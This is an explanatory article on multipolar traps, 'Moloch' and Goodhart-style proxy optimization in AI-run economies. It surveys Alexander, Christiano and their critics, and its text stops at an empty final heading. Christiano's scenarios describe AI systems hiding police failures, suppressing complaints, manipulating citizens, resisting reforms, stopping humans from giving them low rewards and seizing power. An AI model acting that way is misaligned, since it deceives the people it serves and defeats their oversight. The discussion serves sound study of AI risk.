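# Multipolar Traps, "Moloch" and Economies Run by Proxy-Optimizing AI

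## What a multipolar trap is and what proxy optimization is

In a multipolar trap, each of several rivals gains by sacrificing something they all value, so they all sacrifice it and none comes out ahead. In an arms race, for example, each country spends more on weapons because the others do, and all end up with less to spend on their citizens and no more security. Writers on AI often call the pressure behind such traps "Moloch", a name that goes back to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014).

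A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they want, as a school may pursue test scores in place of learning. Proxy optimization, in the bad sense, means pushing a proxy so hard that it no longer tracks what it stood for. From outside, this can look much like a multipolar trap, but it requires only one actor with an imperfect measure, and no rivals.

Both ideas figure in a worry about how AI could change the economy. In a proxy-optimizing AI economy, firms and governments would hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets such as profit or output, and these measures would keep rising while the things people wanted from the economy decayed. Writers on AI risk often describe this as a multipolar trap. Whether they are right affects which remedy should come first. That would be a treaty or law binding all the rivals at once if rivalry drives the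 decay, or building better systems if the decay comes from AI pursuing the wrong targets.

### Two firms and a value that nobody measures

Two hypothetical firms make car seats for children. Each spends time on careful checks that no law requires and no customer can see. Both owners care about the checks and about money, and each can keep or drop the checks. Each outcome has a score in points that covers everything an owner cares about, both money and checks.

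If both firms keep the checks, each owner gets 5. If only one firm drops them, it can deliver sooner and takes customers from the other, so its owner gets 7 and the other owner gets 1. If both drop them, the firms split the customers as before but no longer have the checks, and each owner gets 3.

If the rival keeps its checks, the first firm gets 5 points for keeping its own and 7 for dropping them. If the rival drops its checks, the first firm gets 1 for keeping and 3 for dropping. Dropping is two points better either way, so the owner doesn't have to guess what the rival will do. The second owner reasons the same way. Both drop their checks, and each gets 3 points instead of the 5 they would have got by both keeping them. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that brings its checks back falls from 3 to 1. Neither owner has to be callous for this to happen, since the points already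 include their concern for the checks.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes with four payoffs: the reward for cooperating together (here 5), the temptation to defect alone (7), the punishment when both defect (3) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (1). The argument about each firm's choice depends only on the order of these payoffs. The firms end up in a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player would have gained by changing only their own move.

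It is also a coordination failure, meaning that every actor would prefer another available outcome but none can reach it alone. Economists often reserve that term for a milder case, in which the better outcome would last once everyone reached it. Firms that lay off staff because they all expect a recession may be in this milder case, and could escape it if their expectations changed together. That would not be enough for the car-seat makers, because even at 5 and 5 each gains by dropping. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, an entry in a wiki for AI alignment researchers, has a similar example about scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with one another and win no more money for it. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to break the promise.

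Suppose next that one person buys both car-seat firms. This owner adds the two results together. Keeping the checks in both firms gives 10, keeping them in only one gives 7 + 1 = 8, and dropping them in both gives 6. So the owner keeps them. Whatever customers one firm could win by dropping its checks would come out of the other firm's sales, and the same person owns both. (Here the sizes of the numbers do matter. If a lone dropper got 12 in place of 7, the owner would do best to drop the checks in one firm and keep them in the other.)

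A trap for rivals isn't always bad for everyone else. Two firms in a price war are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who works on game theory and catastrophic risk, says in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023) that competition is generally healthy when individual players' incentives line up with the good of the whole. In the car seat example they don't, and the children who ride in the seats lose along with the owners.

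### One owner and a misleading gauge

The next example has the same single owner and two firms, except that the owner cannot directly see how well the firms are doing and relies on a gauge, the number of seats delivered each week in thousands. With the checks in place, the gauge reads 10, which happens to match the 10 points the firms are actually worth to the owner, so there is no obvious reason to distrust it. Without the checks, it reads 12.

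An owner who makes decisions by the gauge drops the checks, which raises the gauge reading by a fifth and lowers the true score from 10 to 6. The two rivals also reached 6 between them, but this owner had no rival to keep up with.

This failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) retells a popular example from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared the plague paid for dead rats, and later paid one cent per rat tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Rats without tails began to appear in the streets, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people started rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmers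 released their rats and the rat population surged. A single rat-catcher with a monopoly on tails would have had the same reason to breed rats, so the problem did not depend on competition among the many people seeking the bounty.

John and colleagues argue that pressure toward this kind of failure arises whenever someone with a goal rewards or selects others by a proxy, and there are ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal. Nobody has to cheat, because blind trial and error will sooner or later find the easiest way to raise the proxy.

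In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works through a model without competitors that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The world has several good features, resources are limited, and the proxy tracks only some of those features. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy then provably drives every untracked feature down to its lowest possible level, because as long as any resources still go to an untracked feature, the optimizer can raise the proxy by moving them to a tracked one.

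Neth's small example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best attainable world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. This is a clear loss if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

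So optimizing a crude proxy can be better than doing nothing, at least from a poor starting point. Neth's condition for real harm is that some feature the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and that any attainable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. This seems a modest assumption about most things people care about. The theorem covers only where the process ends up, not how soon the damage comes.

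How bad the failure gets also depends on how often the proxy diverges sharply from the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as these extreme gaps become more common, harder optimization eventually stops helping the goal and then harms it, because the search increasingly selects the cases where the gap is largest. Neth worries about AI in particular because developers often train it with a great deal of optimization pressure, and because a system used worldwide can do more harm with a bad proxy than one person can.

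### Two tests

The rival owners and the owner with the gauge do equally badly, but different changes would fix their problems. This difference suggests two tests that can be applied to any case. The tests are this report's own and are not standard.

The *single-actor test*: would the harm remain if all the human actors were one actor with their shared wishes?

The *aligned-systems test*: would the harm remain if every AI system did what its own user wants?

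An outcome fails a test if the harm remains. The single actor in the first test is imaginary and represents everyone with a stake, parents as well as manufacturers, so the test doesn't justify monopoly. Unlike a dictator, this actor has to act on other people's wishes. The test has no clear answer when those wishes directly conflict, but it does separate harms caused by competition among many agents from harms that can arise with only one, a distinction the word "Moloch" can blur. When the host of Clearer Thinking wondered whether Moloch is in play with only one party, Boeree replied that some people would say yes and some no, but preferred to keep the word for competition among many agents. This reference does the same.

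The second test builds on a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano called this property intent alignment. It depends on the system's motives, so a system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted. The aligned-systems test also assumes that the system gets it right, because an intent-aligned system could trust the delivery gauge in good faith and drop the checks by mistake.

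If each car-seat firm lets an AI system decide whether to keep the checks, aligning the systems with their owners solves the gauge problem but not the rivals' problem. A rival's system that does exactly what its owner wants will still drop the checks, because that gives a higher payoff whatever the other firm does (7 rather than 5, or 3 rather than 1). Two systems that could bind each other to a deal might avoid this, but that would be a new way to coordinate. The rivals' case therefore fails the aligned-systems test, though it passes the single-actor test because one owner of both firms would keep the checks. The gauge case fails the single-actor test, since it has only one owner to begin with and merging the actors changes nothing. It passes the aligned-systems test because a system that did what the owner wants would keep the checks whatever the gauge read.

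AI can lead to harm even when the systems themselves behave well. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that alongside accidents and misuse there is structural risk, which comes from how AI changes the incentives and relations between actors. A change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of this risk. They also used the idea to re-examine apparent accidents, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person in the road. The car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their vehicle look bad beside competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more attention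 to norms and institutions that shift everyone's behaviour together. Structural risk is a wider category than the multipolar trap because it also includes markets that AI tips toward monopoly, where few competitors remain to be caught in such a trap.

An outcome can fail both tests. If each of the two rival owners uses an AI system that optimizes for deliveries, both the rivalry and the proxy discourage the checks. The table shows the true total for both firms under each arrangement.

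| | AI systems steer by the gauge | AI systems do what their users want |
|---|---|---|
| **Two rival owners** | 6 | 6 |
| **One owner of both firms** | 6 | 10 |

In the top left corner, where the owners are rivals and their systems follow the gauge, neither remedy works alone. Merging the owners doesn't help because the gauge still favours dropping the checks, and fixing the systems doesn't help because rivalry is enough to produce the harm by itself. Only the two changes together bring back the 10. Someone who tried one remedy and saw it fail might wrongly conclude that the problem it targeted was harmless.

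Real economies may often sit in that corner, because competition itself relies on proxies. One of John and colleagues' examples is the market, a regulator that steers companies by profit when the goal is prosperity and wellbeing. One of the four, Oliver Braganza, had earlier simulated the combination in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). The simulated agents care about a shared goal but compete on an imperfect measure of it, and those who do well on the measure pass on their practices. The agents' own motivation keeps those practices from becoming wholly proxy-driven, but the population can still settle into what Braganza calls "lock-in", where competitive pressure undermines the agents' ability to pursue their shared goal.

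Merging all the competitors would end the race between them but probably not the use of a proxy measure. Someone in charge of a whole industry cannot watch every workshop and would still have to manage the departments by numbers, as large corporations already do.

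## Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014)

Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the essay on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where it stands for a civilization of smokestacks, prisons and money. The first half of the essay is about rivals who fail to cooperate, and many readers remember the whole essay that way. One character in *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue that plays on the essay, calls Moloch "Scott Alexander's god of coordination failures". Later in the essay, Alexander also writes about proxies, and one of the two endings he foresees has only a single actor.

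Alexander starts by asking who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them because they expect the others to enforce them, so the system continues without a dictator.

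This country is in a milder kind of coordination failure than a prisoner's dilemma, because if all the citizens stopped on the same day, none of them would have a reason to start again. Most of Alexander's real examples are harder to escape.

### Rats and fish farms

Alexander gives fourteen examples that he says share one principle. Rivals compete for something, X, and a chance comes up to get more X by giving up something else they value. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but all are worse off. This repeats until they have nothing left to trade away.

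In one example, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their lives lounging and making art. Each has a dozen children. Within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed, and some of every later generation die for lack of food. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats.

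Even a slight survival advantage is enough for the sect to take over. Suppose it starts as one rat in a hundred and its members survive 5 percent more often than the artists. The ratio of artless rats to artists then grows by 5 percent each generation, and the sect is in the majority after about 95 generations. With an advantage of only 1 percent, it takes about 460. No rat has to decide anything for this to happen, because artists who refuse to give up art leave fewer descendants. Any sect that limits itself to two children per couple, or rations the island's nuts so that they last, dies out in the same way.

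The fish farmers, by contrast, make a choice. Alexander first told their story in an FAQ against libertarianism, and José Luis Ricón restates the figures on his blog, Nintil, in a reply to the essay. A lake has 1,000 separately owned fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700 a month.

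Then one farmer switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. If *k* other farmers are polluting, a farmer earns 700 − *k* dollars with a filter and 999 − *k* without one, so going without is always $299 better. The others copy him and everyone is back at zero. They sign a pact, but nobody can enforce it, and it fails in the same way.

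One owner of the whole lake would fit all the filters, since each costs $300 and saves $1 at each of 1,000 farms. Anyone with more than 300 farms would also gain by filtering their own, whatever the rest did. The rats, too, would be fine if a single planner kept their numbers at a comfortable level. For nearly every example, Alexander compares what would be best from a "god's-eye-view" with what people inside the system have reason to do. His god's-eye view is close to the single-actor test, and both the rat and fish-farm examples pass it.

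Alexander thinks competition in the first ten examples is intense enough to push everyone towards bare subsistence. These examples also include arms races, sweatshops and families who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools. In the last four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), something holds competition back, usually social stigma, so people don't starve, but no one can stop obvious waste. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics alone will get fewer striking results than colleagues do, and a journal that starts publishing negative results will look dull beside its competitors. Each would change if everyone else did, so science is another of the milder cases, like the country with the shocks.

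### Four restraints

Alexander gives four reasons why multipolar traps, common as they are, haven't already reduced everyone to subsistence. He calls three of them bad because he doesn't expect them to survive better technology, and he has more hope for the fourth.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. People have recently had a similar surplus, and the economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time" in which they can pursue art and philosophy without losing out to more single-minded competitors. Technology produced this surplus but could also end it, because a mind that runs on a computer could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human child takes nine months and then years of care. The copies could multiply until each had only just enough resources to keep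 running.

Physical limits also restrain exploitation. A slave owner who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them, so at some point cruelty stops being profitable. Alexander thinks drugs and tracking devices would let owners profit from harsher treatment, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep removes the limit.

The third restraint, which he calls utility maximization, is that people often compete by giving others what they want. Companies win partly by pleasing customers, and politicians partly by pleasing voters. But this protects people only while others gain by pleasing them. Once robots do every job better and more cheaply, most people have nothing to offer as workers and, without wages, little to spend as customers.

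That leaves coordination, by which governments, guilds, schools and groups of friends can keep their members out of traps if they combine an agreement with a way of enforcing it. Technology makes it easier for people to organize, but it also gives them ways of trading that no authority can trace or stop. Alexanderthinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hold more than half of all the force there is, so agreements among others could not bind it.

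### A "tiny uncoupling"

Utility maximization is the restraint most relevant to proxies. It works as long as what firms compete for tracks what people want, so it can fail even if competition does not increase.

Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans. However fierce the competition, the owner can't let the coffee get too bad or the Americans will stop buying it, and can't treat the pickers too badly or they will leave. He then supposes that growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, without customers or regulators knowing. This is only a "tiny uncoupling" between selling to Americans and satisfying their values, but he thinks it is enough for growers to sacrifice those values. Similarly, a baby boom that leaves five workers competing for each job would let growers cut wages. Even without these changes, a rare bird nesting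 on the land would have no protection if neither the drinkers nor the pickers cared about it.

Sales are the proxy here, and they no longer reflect the customers' health. The bird is like the untracked features in the theorem Neth discusses.

Even a plantation with no competitors would make more money by using a pesticide that its customers couldn't detect. Competition matters for a scrupulous owner, who could refuse the pesticide and stay in business as a monopolist but might go bankrupt among cheaper rivals. Alexander has this in mind when he insists that such behaviour doesn't require greed. Still, merging all the plantations would not keep the pesticide out of the coffee. The imaginary actor in the single-actor test would keep it out, but only because that actor also drinks the coffee.

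He makes a similar argument about democracy. Politicians compete for votes, and votes track good policy only roughly. Alexander believes that US prison terms are too long and that politicians leave them that way because a single crime by someone they helped release could end their careers.

Alexander's clearest example of proxy optimization is memes, meaning ideas that spread from person to person. The memes that spread are the ones people want to accept and pass on, so, like capitalism and democracy, "they're optimizing for a proxy of making us ...". Chain letters and propaganda spread without being true or useful. This example doesn't fit his general principle very well, because a chain letter has no values of its own to sacrifice for an advantage over other chain letters, and the whole loss falls on the people who read it.

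Las Vegas is an even clearer case. Alexander thought it was glorious that people could build the city and shameful that they did. He attributes the casinos partly to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits that can make a slightly bad bet feel slightly good. A company that owned every casino in the world would have just as much reason to exploit that quirk.

### Two endings and a Gardener

Alexander thinks that without an extraordinary effort, the future will end in one of two ways. He takes the first from Hanson, who has written about emulated people, human minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves. Those who edit out everything that doesn't help them compete would outnumber the rest. Art and love would disappear, and perhaps eventually consciousness, leaving what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children", a society of economic miracles with nobody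 to enjoy them.

This scenario is like the rats' island, but with faster breeding. It is a multipolar trap in the full sense, and a single actor in charge of all the minds could stop it. The aligned-systems test hardly applies, because an emulated mind is a person and has no user. But nothing would improve if each mind did exactly what it wanted, because the minds competing in this scenario already do.

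In the other ending, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence maximizes something arbitrary, traditionally paper clips, and uses up everything else in the universe to do so. Alexander calls this "the ultimate trap, the trap that catches the universe".

This ending isn't a trap by Alexander's own account of what a trap is. The superintelligence has no rival to keep up with. It gives up nothing it values, because it never cared about art or people, and people don't trade anything away for an advantage either. Alexander attributes the outcome to people not being clever enough to direct the machine's efforts properly. A perfectly united humanity with a single laboratory could make that mistake, so this ending fails the single-actor test and passes the aligned-systems test. The fish farms pass the first test but would fail the second if AI systems ran them faithfully for their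 owners.

Alexander probably stretched the word because he saw something common to both endings. "Competition and optimization are blind idiotic processes", he writes, and neither preserves what isn't useful to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) puts this more exactly. Anyone who optimizes for X and is indifferent to Y is in effect optimizing against Y, if Y takes up resources that could go to X. This seems right, and it covers both the rats and the paper clips. But it applies to optimization in general, even by a single optimizer with no competitors.

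One could argue for using "Moloch" to describe both competition among many agents and rule by a single one, because the first can lead to the second. Liv Boeree, a guest on Clearer Thinking, describes Moloch as a god of unhealthy competition or negative-sum games, which leave the players worse off in total. She prefers to keep the word for contests among many agents, but she has heard people argue that a Molochian process ends in a one-party state, because the most ruthless seekers of power beat everyone else and then install a dictatorship. In her view, a benevolent one-party state wouldn't count, since its outcome would be good. Rivalry might similarly explain how a badly designed superintelligence came to exist. It would not explain the harm afterwards, because what happens once a dictator or superintelligence has won depends on the winner's goals.

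Alexander says the opposite of a trap is a garden, a place where one gardener decides what grows. He considers monarchy, since a king has no competitors at home, but a country would then depend on one man's whims and might get a Stalin. (A real ruler also has to keep generals and officials happy, so may not be a single actor.) A small walled garden would not last, because outsiders who kept sacrificing their values would eventually overrun it. He concludes that the only way out is a "Gardener over the entire universe" with human values as its goal, and he hopes a superintelligence can be that Gardener. He writes that "we would be super-doomed" if several superintelligences developed together, but he thinks one might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

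The Gardener and the paper-clip maximizer are both single optimizers with unlimited power and no rivals, and they differ only in their goals. Alexander acknowledges this and makes his hope conditional on the entity sharing human values. His cure for coordination failure therefore assumes that someone has already solved the problem of building an AI with the right goals. If no one has, eliminating all rivals brings about the ultimate trap.

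### The critics

Mowshowitz, a blogger who otherwise admires the essay, thinks it leaves readers far too gloomy about the present. He goes through its fourteen examples and finds that most turn out better than Alexander's account suggests. Coffee isn't repeatedly poisoned, few capitalists pay only the minimum wage, and most people don't die of cancer. As for arms races, many American allies spent so little on defence that the United States complained for years.

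He thinks people who despair are picturing something close to perfect competition. In economics, this means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and exit, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and no seller can afford to care about anything else. Real markets rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

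Even perfect competition would not by itself reduce everyone to subsistence. It removes any profit beyond what owners could earn elsewhere, but wages fall to the minimum only if there are always more workers than work. That condition holds on the rats' island and would hold for minds that could copy themselves at will, so this objection weakens Alexander's sweatshop example more than his first ending.

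Alexander had already conceded some of Mowshowitz's point. His four restraints are meant to explain why things aren't worse, and coffee may be clean because regulators and lawsuits restrain growers rather than because growers were never tempted. Mowshowitz suggests that where people do sacrifice everything to compete, they do it so that others will notice, since it is almost never more efficient. He says he hasn't justified this yet.

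Ricón doubts that people are as selfish as the examples require. He thinks escaping the traps would take little more than people being 95 percent selfish, rather than the 100 percent Alexander seems to assume. In the country with the shocks, someone would sooner or later tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. The family would not kill one of its own, so its members would agree to stop following the rules, then talk to their friends one at a time until nobody was left to enforce them.

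This is persuasive for the shocks, because the better outcome lasts once people reach it. It is less persuasive for the lake. Suppose that being 95 percent selfish means counting a neighbour's dollar as five cents. A farmer who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs 999 neighbours $1 each, which the farmer counts as a loss of only about $50, so the farmer still switches it off. Farmers would leave their filters on only if they counted a neighbour's dollar as at least about 30 cents. On the rats' island, kindness doesn't help unless the rats can also punish cheats, because the kinder rats leave fewer descendants.

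Ricón offers the farmers a better solution, a conditional contract. Each farmer promises to run a filter, but the promises become binding only once all 1,000 have signed. A court then fines anyone who cheats. In Alexander's version, a farmer could stay out of the pact and still enjoy the clean water, but under this contract a single refusal means nobody gets clean water, so each farmer chooses between earning $700 and earning nothing.

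A stubborn farmer could still refuse to sign until each of the others paid him some amount *P*. He would then earn 700 + 999*P* and they would earn 700 − *P* each. The total would still be $700,000, and the lake would be just as clean. But every farmer can try this, and if they all do, perhaps nobody signs. Ricón would leave such disputes to the courts and have the law treat the lake as common property. Alexander could accept all of this, because a court-enforced agreement is what he means by coordination. He worries that no such court will exist for the largest traps.

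Ricón also complains that Alexander groups several different problems under one name. In a dollar auction, people can end up paying ten dollars for one dollar, mainly because they don't see where the bidding will lead. Casinos profit from a flaw in human biology. If a sweatshop owner doesn't care about the workers, their low pay comes from what the owner wants, not from a failure to coordinate. The companies that receive corporate welfare want to keep it, so ending it would not benefit everyone. Ricón also says that the problems at the end of the essay, where it jumps from polluting fishermen to paper clips, are different from the earlier ones.

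Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the essay by asking whether competitors can make up for a lack of one quality with more of another. He used elections as his example. If a campaign can win on appearance *or* substance, candidates will put everything into whichever is easier. But if different groups of voters insist on each, candidates need appearance *and* substance and can't drop either.

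For example, suppose a campaign has ten units of effort, and each unit earns two points if spent on appearance and one if spent on substance. If the points simply add up, the best campaign is all appearance and scores 20. If the result depends on the lower of the two scores, the best campaign spends about 3.3 units on appearance and 6.7 on substance, even though substance is harder to produce. So intense competition can preserve or even strengthen a value that winning requires, but it does not protect anything else, such as the bird on the coffee plantation.

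Armstrong is also less worried than Alexander about the pesticide. He argues that journalists and bloggers can easily spread a story like "our food is harming us", and that technology should make such facts easier to find. He admits that publicity won't work every time.

None of the three critics extends this optimism to a superintelligence. Armstrong says that optimization need not trample everything people value, but that an AI's motivation probably would. Mowshowitz writes that people hold Moloch off each day by saying "not today", and that this won't work against a very powerful AI. Ricón offers no solution to either of Alexander's endings. Their objections weaken the case that ordinary rivalry leads to ruin much more than they weaken the case against a single optimizer with the wrong goal.

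### The ascended economy

Alexander returned to the subject in 2016 in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. In an earlier review of Hanson's book on emulated minds, he had mentioned an economy that drifts away from human control until it has no connection with people. Readers questioned this, and the post is his reply. It describes much of what Andrew Critch later called the Production Web.

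Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program. Each change makes it more profitable. An automated fund buys the company, and its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing and spread to other planets without benefiting anyone.

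Alexander himself raises the obvious objection that people would still be the final customers and shareholders. He mostly accepts it, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain should lead back to something a person wants. He can see this arrangement failing only by accident, and describes two ways that could happen.

One is a closed loop in which a company turns steel into mining robots and sells them for steel, and another uses mining robots to dig up steel and sells it for robots. They could keep trading until they covered the universe with steel and robots. Neither company is trying to keep up with a rival, and one careless founder could have set up both, so merging the human actors would not prevent the loop. Systems that did what their users wanted would stop when nobody wanted any more robots.

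The other is gradual drift. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, each slightly out of line with what the layer below it wants. If every layer kept 99 percent of what the one below wanted and the losses compounded, the hundredth would keep about 37 percent. At 95 percent per layer, it would keep less than 1 percent. Alexander sees a hint of such drift in a real proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure which human need that would serve.

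Competition plays a part, because an automated fund that takes no fees has an advantage over human fund managers. Investors therefore have a reason to switch even if they would prefer to keep people in charge. But Alexander mainly fears the goals the companies would pursue. Governments now restrain companies with rules, and companies look for loopholes. Superintelligent companies would always find one, and the political problem of regulating them would become the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals, which he considers much worse. A program told to maximize shareholder value might kill the shareholders if it predicted that other investors would replace them.

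Alexander doubted that this would happen, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. The problem he describes doesn't depend on it happening, and he thinks ordinary companies already have it. Their goal is to make money, while people want them to make money without doing harm, which is more complicated and much harder to measure.

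## Paul Christiano's economy that gets what it measures (2019 and 2021)

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases a forecast on this gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. In Part I, AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets, people hand them more of the work, and human intentions gradually stop having much effect on where society goes. Part II is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Both parts describe what Christiano expects if people fail to solve intent alignment. He was arguing against the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

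### Why measurable goals get ahead

Christiano gives the example of getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone with this goal can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find actions that lead him to vote for Alice. These methods suit any goal whose results show up soon and are easy to measure, but they don't suit helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. An adviser can't learn to give that help by trial and error, and has to understand why the advice is good.

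Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. This was true long before AI, but machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies.

In a comment on the post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make an old human failing worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, or picking whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way, but he thought this was the most likely way for things to go wrong.

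### A police force that lowers complaints

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people report feeling safer. He describes only how this begins and ends, so the city and the numbers here are hypothetical.

The city has 2,000 crimes a month. Half the victims complain, so the police receive 1,000 complaints. The city asks AI systems to reduce that number, which seems reasonable because less crime should mean fewer complaints. One system plans better patrols that prevent a tenth of the crimes, and complaints fall to 900. Another makes the complaint form longer, so that only 40 percent of victims finish it. Complaints fall to 800, twice the reduction from the patrols, but there are still 2,000 crimes a month.

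More searching makes this worse. To get down to 200 complaints, the police would have to either prevent 80 percent of all crimes, which is the honest way, or discourage all but a tenth of the victims from complaining. Christiano expects such systems to end up hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating and coercing citizens.

At first the city can repair the damage. The council notices the form, bans it and starts a survey of victims. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, used the same trick with the form to argue that things would not get very bad. He thought people would spot it quickly, and that the system would need many rounds of patching before it found a trick nobody noticed. He also expected humans to remain the better abstract reasoners and to still be able to switch systems off.

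Christiano agrees that repairs work for a while. But each repair depends on somebody understanding what went wrong, and he expects the arrangement to become too complicated for that. The city would then give the job of finding bad measures to another AI system. This system also learns by trial and error, so the city has to score it on something measurable, perhaps how few police scandals become public over the next five years. The system could improve that score either by preventing scandals or by hiding them.

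Penalizing misbehavior can also teach an AI system the wrong lesson. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) describes an AI system that disables a server and then gets a low reward from a human. Training might teach the system to stop misbehaving, or to make sure that no human ever gives it a low reward. Either policy avoids the penalty, and Christiano didn't know which one training would produce.

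Finally, suppose the residents demand a phone line that lets anyone complain in a minute. Complaints would jump even if crime didn't change. Every system the city scores on complaints, or on how safe people say they feel, would have a reason to work against it, perhaps by giving councillors arguments for delay. Christiano thinks large repairs eventually meet this kind of opposition from millions of optimizers with simple goals. The same reform hurts all their scores, so they can oppose it without conspiring.

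There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while. Christiano expects some popular movements for reform, most of them badly aimed, and honest disagreement among intellectuals about whether the world is in a good state.

### Where rivals come in

The city's police force has no competitors, and its measure still fails. Other parts of Christiano's account do involve competition. Companies that set out to deliver value, as measured by profit, end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. A monopolist would have the same opportunities, as with the pesticide on Alexander's coffee plantation. Legislators compete for votes, which gives them a reason to look as if they are solving problems. A government without opponents would have the same reason if it used its approval ratings to guide its decisions.

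Rivalry matters most when a country tries to stop. Christiano expects some states to put on the brakes, but "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This is a multipolar trap, at least if every country would prefer that all of them slow down. But he adds that appearing prosperous is one of the goals the systems are pursuing, so a slowdown would meet resistance even under a single world government. Without rivals, slowing down would do much less damage, but people would still have to know when to do it, and they would be relying on information from the systems that had gone wrong.

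Christiano treated competition as making the problem worse. The commenter Wei Dai suggested that some countries might let one AI run their entire economy to get ahead of others, and that this AI could later turn on humanity. Christiano replied that this would compound the risks he described but not change the broad outline. He had chosen a scenario close to business as usual so that readers could separate doubts about the basic risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as war.

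Christiano thinks the basic problems would be the same in a fast takeoff, where AI improves so quickly that it far surpasses people before it has spread through the economy. They would be "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". A lab contains no market and no competing states. Competition with other labs may rush it, which would help explain why it takes the risk, but the failure itself requires only that people judge AI systems by measured results because they can't follow the reasoning.

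Several readers doubted that the slow decline would last. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, half expected the problem to solve itself, since people could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, thought the middle ground between keeping and losing control was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer do so would lose nearly all control over the future.

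Christiano conceded part of this. He said that the period he describes could look very brief to an onlooker, with AI systems taking over by force perhaps about a year later, and that Part I was misleading in that respect. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later clarification, he wrote that misaligned AI systems seeking power are the main way the problem gets "locked in". On that view, people ultimately can't reverse the decline because the AI systems are stronger than they are, and a treaty among humans would come too late.

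### A more competent society (2021)

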